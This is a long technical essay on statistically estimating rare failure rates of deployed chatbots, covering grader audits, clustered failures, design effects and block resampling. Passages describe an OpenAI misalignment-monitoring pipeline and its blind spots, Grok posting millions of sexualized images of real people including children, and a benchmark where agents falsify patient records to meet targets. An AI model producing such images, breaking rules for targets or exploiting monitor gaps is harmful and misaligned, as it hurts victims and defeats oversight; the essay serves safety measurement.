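### Reviewing the flags and auditing the rest

Labeling a random sample wastes nearly all the labels on conversations the grader correctly passed. Two-stage sampling uses labels more efficiently by having people review every flagged conversation and a random share of the unflagged ones. Each failure they find counts as one divided by its chance of selection. A flagged failure counts once because it was certain to be reviewed. If people review 5% of unflagged conversations, a failure found there counts as 20, since on average 19 others like it went unread.

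In the example, reviewers would read 1,024 flagged conversations and find 24 failures. They would also read a sample of about 500,000 unflagged conversations from the full log, where six failures went unflagged. There is a 74% chance that the audit finds none of the six, giving an estimate of 24 failures, and a 23% chance that it finds one, giving an estimate of 44. Over many audits, the estimates average to the true count of 30, although no single audit can produce that number.

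Many failures can go unflagged even if an audit finds none. If the grader had missed 60 failures, an audit of 5% of unflagged conversations would have about a 5% chance of finding none of them. Adding these 60 to the 24 confirmed failures gives an upper bound of about 84 for the log. A bound on the long-run rate must also allow for random variation in how many failures occurred during the logged period. One simple way is to add a 97.5% upper bound for flagged failures to one for unflagged failures, so that the chance of either being too low is at most 5%. The bounds are about 36 failures in flagged conversations and 74 in those the grader passed as harmless, or 11 per million in total, compared with 4.1 for a perfect grader.

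OpenAI uses a similar design to monitor its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a first layer of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag still goes to the next layer. Internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to that layer. Anyone estimating an overall rate would therefore have to count each failure from those sources once and each failure from the random 5% twenty times.

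The system is meant to catch misbehaviour, and the next layer is another model, so a clean result on the 5% would show only that a second model found nothing. OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases from its external deployments to its human reviewers, so a rate estimated for that traffic would lack trusted labels.

The table compares the methods on the example log when each has 100,000 trusted labels. The Rogan-Gladen figure assumes the developer already knows the sensitivity.

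| Method | Use of the trusted labels | Standard deviation per million |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | Random sample | 5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Random sample, to estimate the false-positive rate | 40 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | Random sample, to estimate the grader's average error | 32 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | The same random sample | 5.4 |
| Two-stage sampling | Every flag and a random 1% of the rest | 2.5 |

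Two-stage sampling gives an estimate with less than half the standard deviation of one based on trusted labels alone, but it doesn't lower the upper bound. If a 1% audit finds no failures, about 300 could still be missing. Adding the 24 known failures gives an upper bound of 32 per million, compared with 30 per million from a plain random sample of 100,000 with no failures.

Stratified sampling, in which reviewers divide the unflagged conversations by risk and read a larger share of the riskier ones, involves the same trade-off. Suppose the 100,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations contain five of the six missed failures. Reviewers could read all of these and use their other 400,000 labels on a random 4% of the remainder. The standard deviation of the estimate would fall from about 11 failures to 5. But if the 4% sample contained no failures, up to 74 could remain in the unread conversations,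 compared with 60 before. A developer who wants a low upper bound has to read a large share of the conversations that look safest.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and scaling up the audit results multiplies them. If reviewers wrongly called 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 a failure, an audit of 500,000 would produce 500 false failures. With each counted as 20, they would add 10,000 failures to the estimate. A second careful review of every apparent failure can remove most of these, but it can't find failures that the first reviewer missed. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) found in simulations of content moderation that targeted sampling can greatly reduce variance, but can introduce bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds don't suit the true rate.

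### Prevalence on content platforms

Social media companies face much the same task when they estimate the prevalence of harmful content, usually measured as the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule. These studies used to depend on human reviewers, so platforms ran them infrequently. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Labeling with a language model made the work about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper.

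Each day Pinterest draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. Every item with views has some chance of selection, even without a score. Pinterest never uses the risk score as a label, and it divides each item's contribution to the estimate by the item's selection probability, so an inaccurate score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Very unequal weights can let a few items dominate the estimate, so Pinterest also tracks how many equally weighted items would provide the same information.

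Dobi and colleagues also warn about false positives. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is almost double the true one. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example log, the false-positive rate is 98% of the measured rate, far above Pinterest's threshold. But the correction is too unstable to use at that level, so it is better to review the flags.

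Pinterest estimates its labelling model's error rates by having experts label items drawn with the same random design as the main sample. A collection of known violations would be easier to assemble, but it could give the wrong sensitivity. For example, if a chatbot developer tests a grader on failures that the same grader found, the measured sensitivity will be near 100%, however many failures the grader missed in the rest of the log.

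False positives push a rare rate upward, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have checked it. The system relabels the same items, and experts review the positives that affect the estimate most. These checks also help when a grader changes. For example, a new version of one MagicSchool grader cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

Pinterest can label an image once and apply that label to every view of it, so a few thousand labels can represent a large share of what people saw. Chatbot developers have to label each conversation separately because conversations are mostly different from one another. The example chatbot's failures are also over 300 times rarer than violations with a prevalence of 0.1%.

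### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many monitors of AI agents read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so graders that depend on that reasoning may miss more failures.

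A drop in the grader's sensitivity would hardly change the flag count. If the example grader's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, it would catch 18 failures instead of 24, and total flags would fall from 1,024 to 1,018. A developer who reviewed every flag but still assumed 80% sensitivity would estimate 22.5 failures and might conclude that the chatbot had become safer.

A random audit can reveal the missed failures only if its reviewers can recognise them without the reasoning. A second model that reads the same reasoning may well overlook the same failures. If a reviewer catches only half of what the first grader missed, a 5% audit that finds no missed failures is compatible with about 120 of them instead of 60.

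## Why do failures arrive in clusters, and how much does this weaken the evidence?

The bound of 4.1 failures per million was calculated as if the 30 failures in the example log were independent, but 20 of them came from one attack. Those 20 are weaker evidence about the long-run rate than 20 unrelated failures would be, because there could be two such attacks in the next 100 days or none.

### What ties failures together

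Reliability engineers have long known that software failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. The inputs that make a program fail often resemble one another, so a run of similar inputs can cause a run of failures. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also get harder for a while, as when a driverless car meets a sudden change on the road.

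Chatbots and agents have their own versions of these causes. A user who gets a refusal may reword the request until one version works, then reuse that version. In a long conversation the model rereads its earlier answers, so one harmful answer can lead to another, which matters if each message is counted as a unit. When many agents depend on the same tool, one false or malicious result can mislead them all at once. The table lists the main causes and what a log must contain for an analyst to recognise each.

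| Cause | What the failures share | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| One user trying repeatedly | A person with a goal | Account identifier |
| One long conversation | Earlier messages, including earlier failures | Conversation identifier |
| A method that spreads online | A wording or technique | Text of the requests |
| A faulty release | A model version or new feature | Version number |
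| An outage in a safeguard | A period without protection | Status of the safeguard at each use |
| Many agents sharing a tool | The tool's output | Name of the tool and what it returned |

Some causes can produce far more failures than others. Usage limits cap how many failures one user can cause, but a faulty release can affect every conversation until the developer withdraws it. Causes can also combine. Suppose again that a filter stops nine out of ten harmful answers. If it broke down for a whole ordinary day, the example chatbot's expected failures would rise from 0.1 to 1. On the day of the attack, they would rise from 20 to 200.

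### The wave of Grok images around New Year 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it altered photos at users' request. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests, many of them to undress women and children in real photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, when X limited the feature to some paying users. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days.

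This cluster of failures had several causes. Grok's editing feature was new, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Its safeguards let the requests through, and anyone on X could see the results and try the same thing. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* adds that users exchange tips on Telegram.

Outsiders made two estimates of how many images were sexualized. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images of women, the other classified whether those images were sexual, and people checked some of the results. The resulting conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images.

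The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, instead drew a random sample of 20,000 images posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted images, so the estimated totals are 3.0 million sexualized images, including about 23,300 that probably showed children. CCDH's total is higher partly because it covered two more days and included men and children.

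Treating the 101 images as a Poisson count gives a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the second total. Grading errors could matter as much as this sampling error. CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini to assess the images, according to Red Hot Cyber. If the model had wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be false positives.

The images' common cause doesn't widen CCDH's interval, because CCDH drew at random from images that already existed. Its sample gives a sound estimate for those eleven days however clustered the images were. Clustering matters when someone uses a log to predict another period. Suppose 41% of the images from the nine days before 31 December were also sexualized, or about 128,000 images. If images were independent, the 95% prediction bound for the next nine days would be less than 1% higher, but the Times's estimate for those days is 14 times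 as high.

A rate per image might have missed most of this. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. The sample ran from 25 December to 1 January and the number of images rose sharply afterwards, so the share may already have been high before the peak. The follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), puts the share below 10% by 13–14 January. This drop applies only to X, because the new restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own app and website.

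A cluster of failures that looks like a change in conditions in a two-week log might look like one of several bursts in a ten-year log. A forecast is possible only if the cluster is one of several bursts that recur at a steady rate, and a single burst can't establish that.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

The design effect is the factor by which dependence between conversations increases the variance of an estimate. The number of conversations divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise estimate.

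For a log in time order, let ρ_k be the correlation between the outcome of one conversation and the outcome k conversations later. The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, and n − k pairs lie k conversations apart. This gives

design effect = 1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/n)ρ₁ + (1 − 2/n)ρ₂ + … ]

If the correlation between observations shrinks by the same factor ρ with each step between them, the effective sample size is about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) uses this formula to compare time series fairly. At ρ = 0.8, a series of 18,000 observations has an effective sample size of 2,000. The paper's proofs use a stricter method that keeps only observations far enough apart to be nearly independent, about 230 in such a series. The effective sample size therefore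 depends on how the data will be used.

A second formula suits logs that fall into groups, such as days or users. If each group has m conversations and any two in the same group have correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. With 100,000 conversations a day, a correlation of 0.00013 gives a design effect of about 14.

When failures are rare, an easier way to get the same result is to square the number of failures in each group and add the squares. In the example log, the day of the attack contributes 20² = 400 and the other ten failures contribute 1 each, for a total of 410. If all 30 failures had been unrelated, each would form its own group and the sum would be 30, the usual Poisson variance. The design effect is therefore 410/30, or about 13.7. This is also the average size of the burst that a failure belongs to, since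 20 failures belong to a burst of 20 and ten to a burst of one.

The standard error of the count is the square root of the variance, so it rises from 5.5 to 20.2. The normal-approximation bound becomes 30 + 1.645 × 20.2, or about 63 failures, which is 6.3 per million instead of 3.9. The effective sample size is about 730,000 conversations, and the 30 failures provide about as much information as two independent ones.

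This calculation assumes that different days are independent. If the same attack had continued for three days, the developer would have to treat those days as one group. The calculation also depends almost entirely on one burst, because the design effect would be 1 without the day of the attack.

Design effects this large occur in practice. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of network attacks that judges 16 consecutive traffic records at a time, moving forward one record after each judgement. It compared the usual confidence interval for the detector's accuracy with one from block resampling, which keeps neighbouring results together. In one test, 469,029 judgements were equivalent to about 25,000 independent ones, a design effect of 18. In another, on traffic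 from a different day than the training data, 306,051 were equivalent to about 1,900, a design effect of about 160. Overlap between neighbouring judgements can produce a factor of at most 16, so most of the dependence in the second test must have come from the traffic itself.

### When bursts arrive at random

The compound Poisson model describes a log like the example more fully. Bursts start at random and independently of one another, and each brings some number K of failures. If a period has b bursts on average, the total number of failures has

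mean = b × (average of K)

variance = b × (average of K²)

If every burst is a single failure, the variance equals the mean and the model reduces to the ordinary Poisson distribution. The example log has 11 bursts with an average size of 2.7 and an average squared size of 37.3, so the estimated variance is again 410. The variance depends on the squared size because each burst adds all its failures at once.

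The model gives a better prediction bound than the earlier figure of 39 failures. If each attack causes 20 failures, and the next 100 days bring an average of one attack and ten single failures, the 95% bound is 70 failures. It is this high because there is about an 8% chance of three or more attacks.

A confidence bound of 6.3 per million is still too low. Suppose the true averages were three attacks of 20 failures and ten single failures every 100 days, a rate of 7 per million. About 20% of logs would then contain at most one attack, and nearly all of these would give a bound below 7. The rule would therefore give a bound at least as high as the true rate for about 80% of logs, instead of 95%. The normal approximation works well when a log contains many bursts of similar size, but this log contains a single large burst.

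It is more careful to bound the attacks and the single failures separately. At 97.5% confidence for each, one logged attack is compatible with a long-run average of up to 5.6 attacks per 100 days, and ten logged single failures are compatible with an average of up to 18.4. If every attack causes 20 failures, the upper bound on the total is 5.6 × 20 + 18.4, or about 130 failures per 100 days.

| Assumption about the 30 failures | 95% upper bound per million |
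|---|---|
| Independent, normal approximation | 3.9 |
| Independent, exact method | 4.1 |
| Clustered by day, normal approximation | 6.3 |
| Attacks and single failures bounded separately, 20 failures per attack | 13 |

I would report the 13. Even that figure is calculated as if we knew the size of an attack, and we can learn almost nothing from one attack about how much larger the next could be.

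More traffic may not help much either. If new attack methods appear at the same monthly rate however busy the chatbot is, ten times the traffic would enlarge the burst from 20 failures to 200 without adding more bursts. The single failures would also rise to 100, so the standard error would still be about two thirds of the count. The developer needs a log that covers more time to learn how often attacks happen.

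### The extremal index

Extreme-value statistics, the study of rare large events such as floods, measures clustering with the extremal index, θ. Values in a series that exceed a high threshold, called exceedances, can arrive in clusters. θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances, in the limit of a very high threshold, so 1/θ is the average cluster size. θ is 1 when exceedances come singly and approaches 0 as clusters grow.

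If each failure counts as an exceedance, the example log has an extremal index (θ) of 11/30, or 0.37. Logs with the same index can have very different design effects, because the index depends only on the average burst size, while large bursts contribute disproportionately to the design effect. If the 30 failures had come in eight bursts of three and three bursts of two, θ would still be 0.37, but the design effect would be only 2.8.

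The extremal index θ is the right correction for the chance of seeing no failures, because a period is free of failures only if no burst starts in it. For n conversations with failure rate p, that chance is about e^(−θnp) instead of e^(−np). On an average day in the example, the chance of no failure is 74% assuming independence and 90% with the correction. The log had no failures on 89% of days.

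The rule of three changes in the same way, from 3/n to 3/(θn). If the example log had contained no failures, and we assume that failures still come in bursts of the same average size, the bound would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 per million, a factor of 2.7 rather than 13.7. But a log with no failures has no bursts to measure, so the developer would have to get θ from another source.

### Why test runs can look independent

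Dependence can be much weaker in controlled tests. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had AI agents work in small groups on 30,820 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored every result with fixed code. Across 19 combinations of agent and test condition, the largest design effect was 1.15, which widens a confidence interval by only about 7%. Many values were below 1, a sign of slight negative dependence.

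The same study found that when one copy of a model handed its work to another copy, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Failures were strongly dependent between agents on the same task but almost independent from one task to the next.

The test procedure explains much of this. A hash of each task's identifier chose the type of task, which scattered similar tasks through the run. The sampling settings never changed. No users could retry a request or pass on a method that worked. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran the whole campaign in about four hours on one day, so a problem that arises once a month would probably not have appeared. These choices are mostly sensible for comparing models, but they remove the causes that make failures cluster in deployment.

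Their formula also compared only tasks up to ten apart. In the example log, the 20 failures from the attack are spread over a day of 100,000 conversations, about 5,000 apart on average. If they fell at random times that day, there is a 96% chance that no two are within ten conversations of each other. The same check would then give a design effect of about 1, although the log's design effect is 13.7.

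Failures were also common in these tests, and in one of the main conditions each agent failed more than a third of its tasks. A low design effect at that rate is little evidence about rare failures, which may depend on an unusual attack or outage, so a developer should estimate the design effect from the deployment log itself.

### When correlation matters for a clean record

A clean record poses a harder problem, because it contains no failures from which to estimate clustering. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how confident an assessor can be in software that has passed every test if the tests may be correlated. They use a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability x and the probability r that one failure directly follows another. The chance of n uses without a failure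 is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If r equals x, uses are independent and the chance of a clean record reduces to (1 − x)^n. If r is 1, either every use fails or none does, and that chance is 1 − x however long the record is. A program with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. Between these extremes, n uses provide about as much evidence as n(1 − r) independent ones, so 1 − r acts as the extremal index.

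The assessor needs to state only a few beliefs, such as how likely positive correlation is, and the method finds the lowest confidence compatible with those beliefs and the test results. In one example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor starts 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because a long enough clean record is implausible if tests are independent with any fixed failure probability above zero, but remains just as likely if they are perfectly correlated.

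In another of their examples, the 99% upper bound after 100,000 tests without a failure is 47 failures per million if the assessor is sure that tests aren't positively correlated. If the assessor gives positive correlation even a 0.35% probability, the bound rises to 100,000 per million, or one failure in every ten uses.

If the software might have no faults at all, which is conceivable for a simple reactor protection system, confidence rises towards a ceiling below 100% instead of collapsing. By Salako and Zhao's formula, someone who starts with 70% confidence that the software is perfect and 5% confidence in positive correlation could reach about 93%. This helps little with a chatbot, because nobody expects one to be perfect.

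Correlation matters less when the record is short or the assessor already has strong reasons for confidence. Mild correlation changes classical confidence bounds only slightly, and negative correlation has almost no effect on a record without failures. A few failures can even help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Enough tests without failures afterwards can bring confidence close to certainty, provided the assessor didn't begin with too strong a belief in correlation.

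The example log contains such a mixture, but the model wouldn't detect its clustering. The model accounts only for whether one failure directly follows another, and the 20 failures from the attack probably had thousands of successful conversations between them. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model can't represent dependence over longer distances or changes after software updates.

If a log with no failures ends before an attack method becomes known, another ten million conversations from the same period would do little to show how the chatbot will respond once people start using that method. The log has much the same weakness as it would under perfect correlation, where either all conversations fail or none do, even though correlation that strong seems unlikely for a chatbot.

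## How does block resampling work, and when does it fail for rare failures?

The bound of 6.3 failures per million for clustered failures relied on a normal approximation, which fits badly when one burst accounts for two thirds of the count. Block resampling avoids that approximation by building thousands of artificial logs from whole stretches of the real log, redrawn at random. The spread of their failure counts shows how much the real count could have varied, and the analyst doesn't need to model what ties failures together. However, an artificial log can contain only what the real log contains, so the method is unreliable when much of the risk comes from bursts that a log can easily miss.

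### The ordinary bootstrap

Block resampling extends the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. In the ordinary bootstrap, a computer draws 10 million conversations at random from the 10 million in the example log, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some conversations turn up several times and others never, so a redrawn log might contain 26 failures or 35. After thousands of repetitions, about 95% of the redrawn logs have 39 failures or fewer. The percentile method, the simplest way to get an upper bound, takes 39 failures in 10 million conversations as the bound, or 3.9 per million.

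That is the same bound as the normal approximation for independent failures, because the bootstrap draws every failure separately. A redrawn log contains about 20 of the attack's failures, give or take nine, and almost never 0 or 40. But the next 100 days could easily bring no attacks or two attacks. Politis (2003), in *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*, credits Singh with recognising in 1981 that this error doesn't disappear as the series gets longer. Redrawing scrambles the order of the data, so the estimated variance leaves out every covariance between observations. For the example log, the estimate is 30, compared with 410 when the calculation allows for clustering.

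### Redrawing whole days

If the computer redraws whole days, the 20 failures stay together. It draws 100 times from the log's 100 days, again putting each day back, so each draw has a 1% chance of picking the day of the attack.

| Times the attack day appears | Share of artificial logs | Typical number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 30 |
| 2 | 18% | 50 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 70 or more |

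The 95th percentile falls among the resampled logs that contain the attack day three times, at about 70 failures, so the upper bound is about 7 failures per million.

The earlier prediction bound for the next 100 days was also 70 failures, because it was calculated using one attack and ten single failures as the true averages. Allowing for error in those averages raises the bound. Adding the variance of the logged count to the variance of the count for the next 100 days gives about 77 failures by a normal approximation.

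Analysts can also get an upper bound from the lower end of the artificial counts. Their 5th percentile is 7 failures, 23 fewer than the 30 in the real log. If a log can easily fall 23 failures short of the true average, that average could be 53, or 5.3 per million. The two bounds differ by a third because the artificial counts are lopsided. They would nearly agree if the counts were spread evenly around 30.

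### Moving, circular and stationary blocks

One-day blocks are enough only if no burst lasts longer than a day. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, gave a general method for longer dependence, now called the moving-block bootstrap, and Liu and Singh developed a closely related one at about the same time. For the example log it works as follows:

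1. Choose a block length, such as seven days.
2. List every run of seven consecutive days. Days 1 to 7 form one block, days 2 to 8 the next, and so on, which makes 94 overlapping blocks.
3. Draw blocks at random, putting each one back, until they cover at least 100 days. This takes 15 blocks.
4. Join the blocks end to end and cut the result off after 100 days.
5. Count the failures in this artificial log.
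6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the counts as the upper bound.

This method undersamples the ends of the log, because day 1 belongs to only one of the 94 blocks while day 50 belongs to seven. If the attack had come on day 1, it would appear in about one artificial log in seven, and the artificial logs would average 14 failures instead of 30.

Politis and Romano's circular version solves this by treating day 1 as the day after day 100. A block can then start on day 98 and end on day 4, and every day belongs to exactly seven blocks. Alemayehu and colleagues tested their network attack detector using circular blocks that wrapped around within each continuous run of traffic, so no block joined two unrelated runs.

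Politis and Romano also developed a version with blocks of random length, in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994). With an average length of seven days, the computer copies one day, then continues to the following day with probability 6/7 or jumps to a random day with probability 1/7. Fixed seven-day blocks put a join after every seventh day, so the artificial series behaves differently at different positions even if the original doesn't. Random lengths remove that pattern. Politis and White report in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap* (2004) that random lengths estimate the variance less accurately than fixed lengths when each method uses its best block length, but that a badly chosen length affects the results less.

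The joins between blocks do little harm to a total count, apart from cutting some bursts in two. They can ruin a statistic that depends on the order of the data, because they put observations side by side that were not adjacent in the log. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) describes Kunsch's solution of first recording the pairs of neighbouring observations and then resampling blocks of pairs.

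*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) shows what can happen without this step. Rahman and Tabassum followed models that predict loan defaults over nine years and measured how much each model's performance changed from one year to the next. To get intervals, they redrew the nine years in random order. For a model that they never updated, the average change was 0.0321, just below its own 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.078. Redrawing the eight year-to-year changes instead would have kept consecutive years together, although eight is still very few. They call the intervals an exploratory check because they had so few years.

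### How long should a block be?

Suppose the attack in the example log had run from noon to noon, with ten failures on each of two days. Resampling one-day blocks would split it into two unrelated bursts of ten. Longer blocks usually keep the two days together, but each artificial log then consists of fewer blocks, which limits how much the logs can differ. The table gives the standard deviation of the failure count with circular blocks, averaged over the possible positions of the ten single failures.

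| Block length in days | Standard deviation of the failure count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 |

If attacks of 20 failures come once per 100 days on average, the compound Poisson model gives a standard deviation of 20.2 for the number of failures in the log. Block resampling comes closest to this value with blocks of five to ten days. With blocks of 100 days, every artificial log is the original with a different starting day, so it always has 30 failures and the estimated standard deviation is zero.

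Kunsch's theory requires blocks to get longer as the series grows, but to make up an ever smaller share of it. Politis and White give a formula for the best length b when N observations are available and the aim is to estimate the variance of an average with circular blocks:

b = (2G²/D)^(1/3) × N^(1/3)

G is the sum of the covariances between observations at every distance, both before and after, each multiplied by the distance. D is 4/3 times the square of the sum of all covariances, including the variance itself. In the noon-to-noon example, the variance of the daily count is about 2.0 and the covariance between neighbouring days is about 0.94. G is then 1.9 and D is 20, which gives a block of about three days. Block length grows with the cube root of the log's length, so a log eight times as long would need blocks only twice as long.

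The analyst also has to decide at what distance the covariances become negligible, because the noise from adding up thousands of estimates would swamp the real covariances. Politis and White recommend plotting the correlation at each distance and finding where it becomes negligible. Their formula uses covariances up to twice that distance and gives less weight to the more distant half.

This rule suits daily counts better than individual conversations. In the original example log, neighbouring days are practically uncorrelated, so the rule would correctly select one-day blocks. But the attack's failures are thousands of conversations apart, so an analyst who applied the rule to individual conversations and checked for correlation only over short distances would choose blocks far too short to contain the burst.

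Bühlmann points out that the block length has no practically relevant interpretation, and in 2002 there were no good diagnostics for it, so it makes sense to try several lengths. Alemayehu and colleagues used blocks of 16 to 1,024 judgements. On one dataset, the interval for their detector's false-positive rate widened from 0.51–0.72% with the shortest blocks to 0.40–0.85% with the longest. Redrawing whole files of traffic gave 0.16–1.78%, because a few of the 17 files contained most of the false alarms and even the longest blocks had missed most of the variation between files.

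Blocks that are too long can also make an interval too narrow. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, studied the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that AI agents use to find and call outside tools. On average, 11.9% of the registry's entries changed within 30 days. This average came from 60 overlapping periods, which Bharti resampled in blocks of 40 in the first version of the paper. After Bharti shortened the blocks to 29 periods, the 95% interval widened from 11.6–12.2% to 11.5–12.4%.

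A block of 29 periods was still almost half the 60-period series. Bharti found that the interval was widest with blocks of 20 to 25 periods and shrank towards zero as the blocks approached the full series, the same pattern as in the table. The three non-overlapping periods had values of 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%, and the corrected interval excluded one of them. Bharti therefore used the spread of those three values as the main measure of uncertainty.

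### Redrawing users as well as days

Day blocks don't keep failures together if one user causes them on many days. The analyst can instead resample users, each with all of their conversations, or resample whole conversations if the failure rate is measured per message.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) redraws whole test scenarios for this reason. The benchmark gives an agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking rules, for instance by falsifying patient records. Each of the 40 scenarios has two versions with the same files and tools but different instructions, and the paper always redraws both versions together.

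If 20 different users had copied the same attack in the example log, redrawing users alone would treat each failure as its own group, and the bound would fall back to 3.9 per million, which is too low. To allow for both kinds of dependence, the computer can draw days and users separately, then multiply the number of times each conversation's day was drawn by the number of times its user was drawn. A conversation whose day was drawn twice and whose user was drawn three times then counts six times.

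Suppose one user had caused five of the ten single failures. Counting every pair of failures that share a day or a user raises the estimated variance from 410 to 430. The crossed redraw gives about 490, because it counts each failure's own variance three times instead of once. This overstates the uncertainty only slightly here, but it would triple the estimated variance in a log without clusters. The crossed redraw also requires account identifiers, which a developer may have removed to protect users.

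### Logs that change over time

Block resampling assumes that the log is stationary, so that a week from the first month could just as well have come from the third. Politis reports that the method tolerates mild changes. It also assumes that stretches of the log far apart in time are almost unrelated. If the log has a weekly cycle, the blocks must be whole weeks that all start on the same weekday, so the example log would have 14 different seven-day blocks instead of 94.

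A lasting change in the failure rate causes more trouble. If the rate doubled halfway through the log, the artificial logs would mix days from both halves, and their average would be too low for the months ahead. A local block method preserves a slow rise or fall by replacing each stretch only with stretches from nearby, say within 15 days, but each part of the estimate then relies on little data. Suppose the developer wants the current rate and resamples only the last 30 days, which contain three single failures and no attack. The bound is about 2 per million, but if attacks still come once per 100 days on average, the true rate is 3 per million.

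*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) presents an alternative to block resampling for a moving average that gives the most weight to recent observations. The method multiplies each observation's deviation from the average by a random factor. Factors at neighbouring times are similar, which preserves the dependence between observations without using blocks.

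They tested it on 150 simulated series of 3,500 observations for each set of conditions and checked how often a 90% band contained the true smoothed level at every moment. A circular block bootstrap reached 90% only when the moving average had a large effective sample size, which here depends on the weights alone. Their own method also fell slightly below 90% when the effective sample size was small and neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.6. Most of these series had normally distributed noise. Daily failure counts, which are nearly always zero, are probably harder to handle.

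Dependence can also last too long for any practical block. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) compared methods on simulated series with strong memory, in which even distant observations remain related. Moving-block resampling substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Using intact stretches of the original series, without pasting them together, worked much better. A deployment log might have strong memory if, for instance, attackers kept returning to the same methods for months.

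### When the log has missed a burst

Block resampling can fail badly for rare failures even when conditions are stationary. Suppose attacks that each cause 20 failures arrive at random, on average once per 100 days, and there are also ten single failures per 100 days. The long-run failure rate is 3 per million. About 37% of 100-day logs contain no attack.

A log without an attack typically has ten failures on ten different days. Resampling its days gives an upper bound of 1.5 per million, and the exact Poisson method gives 1.7. Both bounds are about half the true rate. Logs with at least one attack almost always give a bound above 3 per million, so the bound from resampling days is above the true rate in about 63% of logs instead of 95%.

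The developer can't discover this from the log, because the failures look independent, the design effect is about 1, and different block lengths give similar bounds.

With a 300-day log, coverage would still be only about 88%. 5% of such logs would contain no attacks, and another 15% would contain one instead of the average three. The bound would be too low for all the logs with no attacks and about half of those with one. Coverage is much lower when attacks are rarer and larger. If attacks came once per 1,000 days and caused 200 failures each, the long-run rate would still be 3 per million, but the coverage of a 100-day log would be about 10%.

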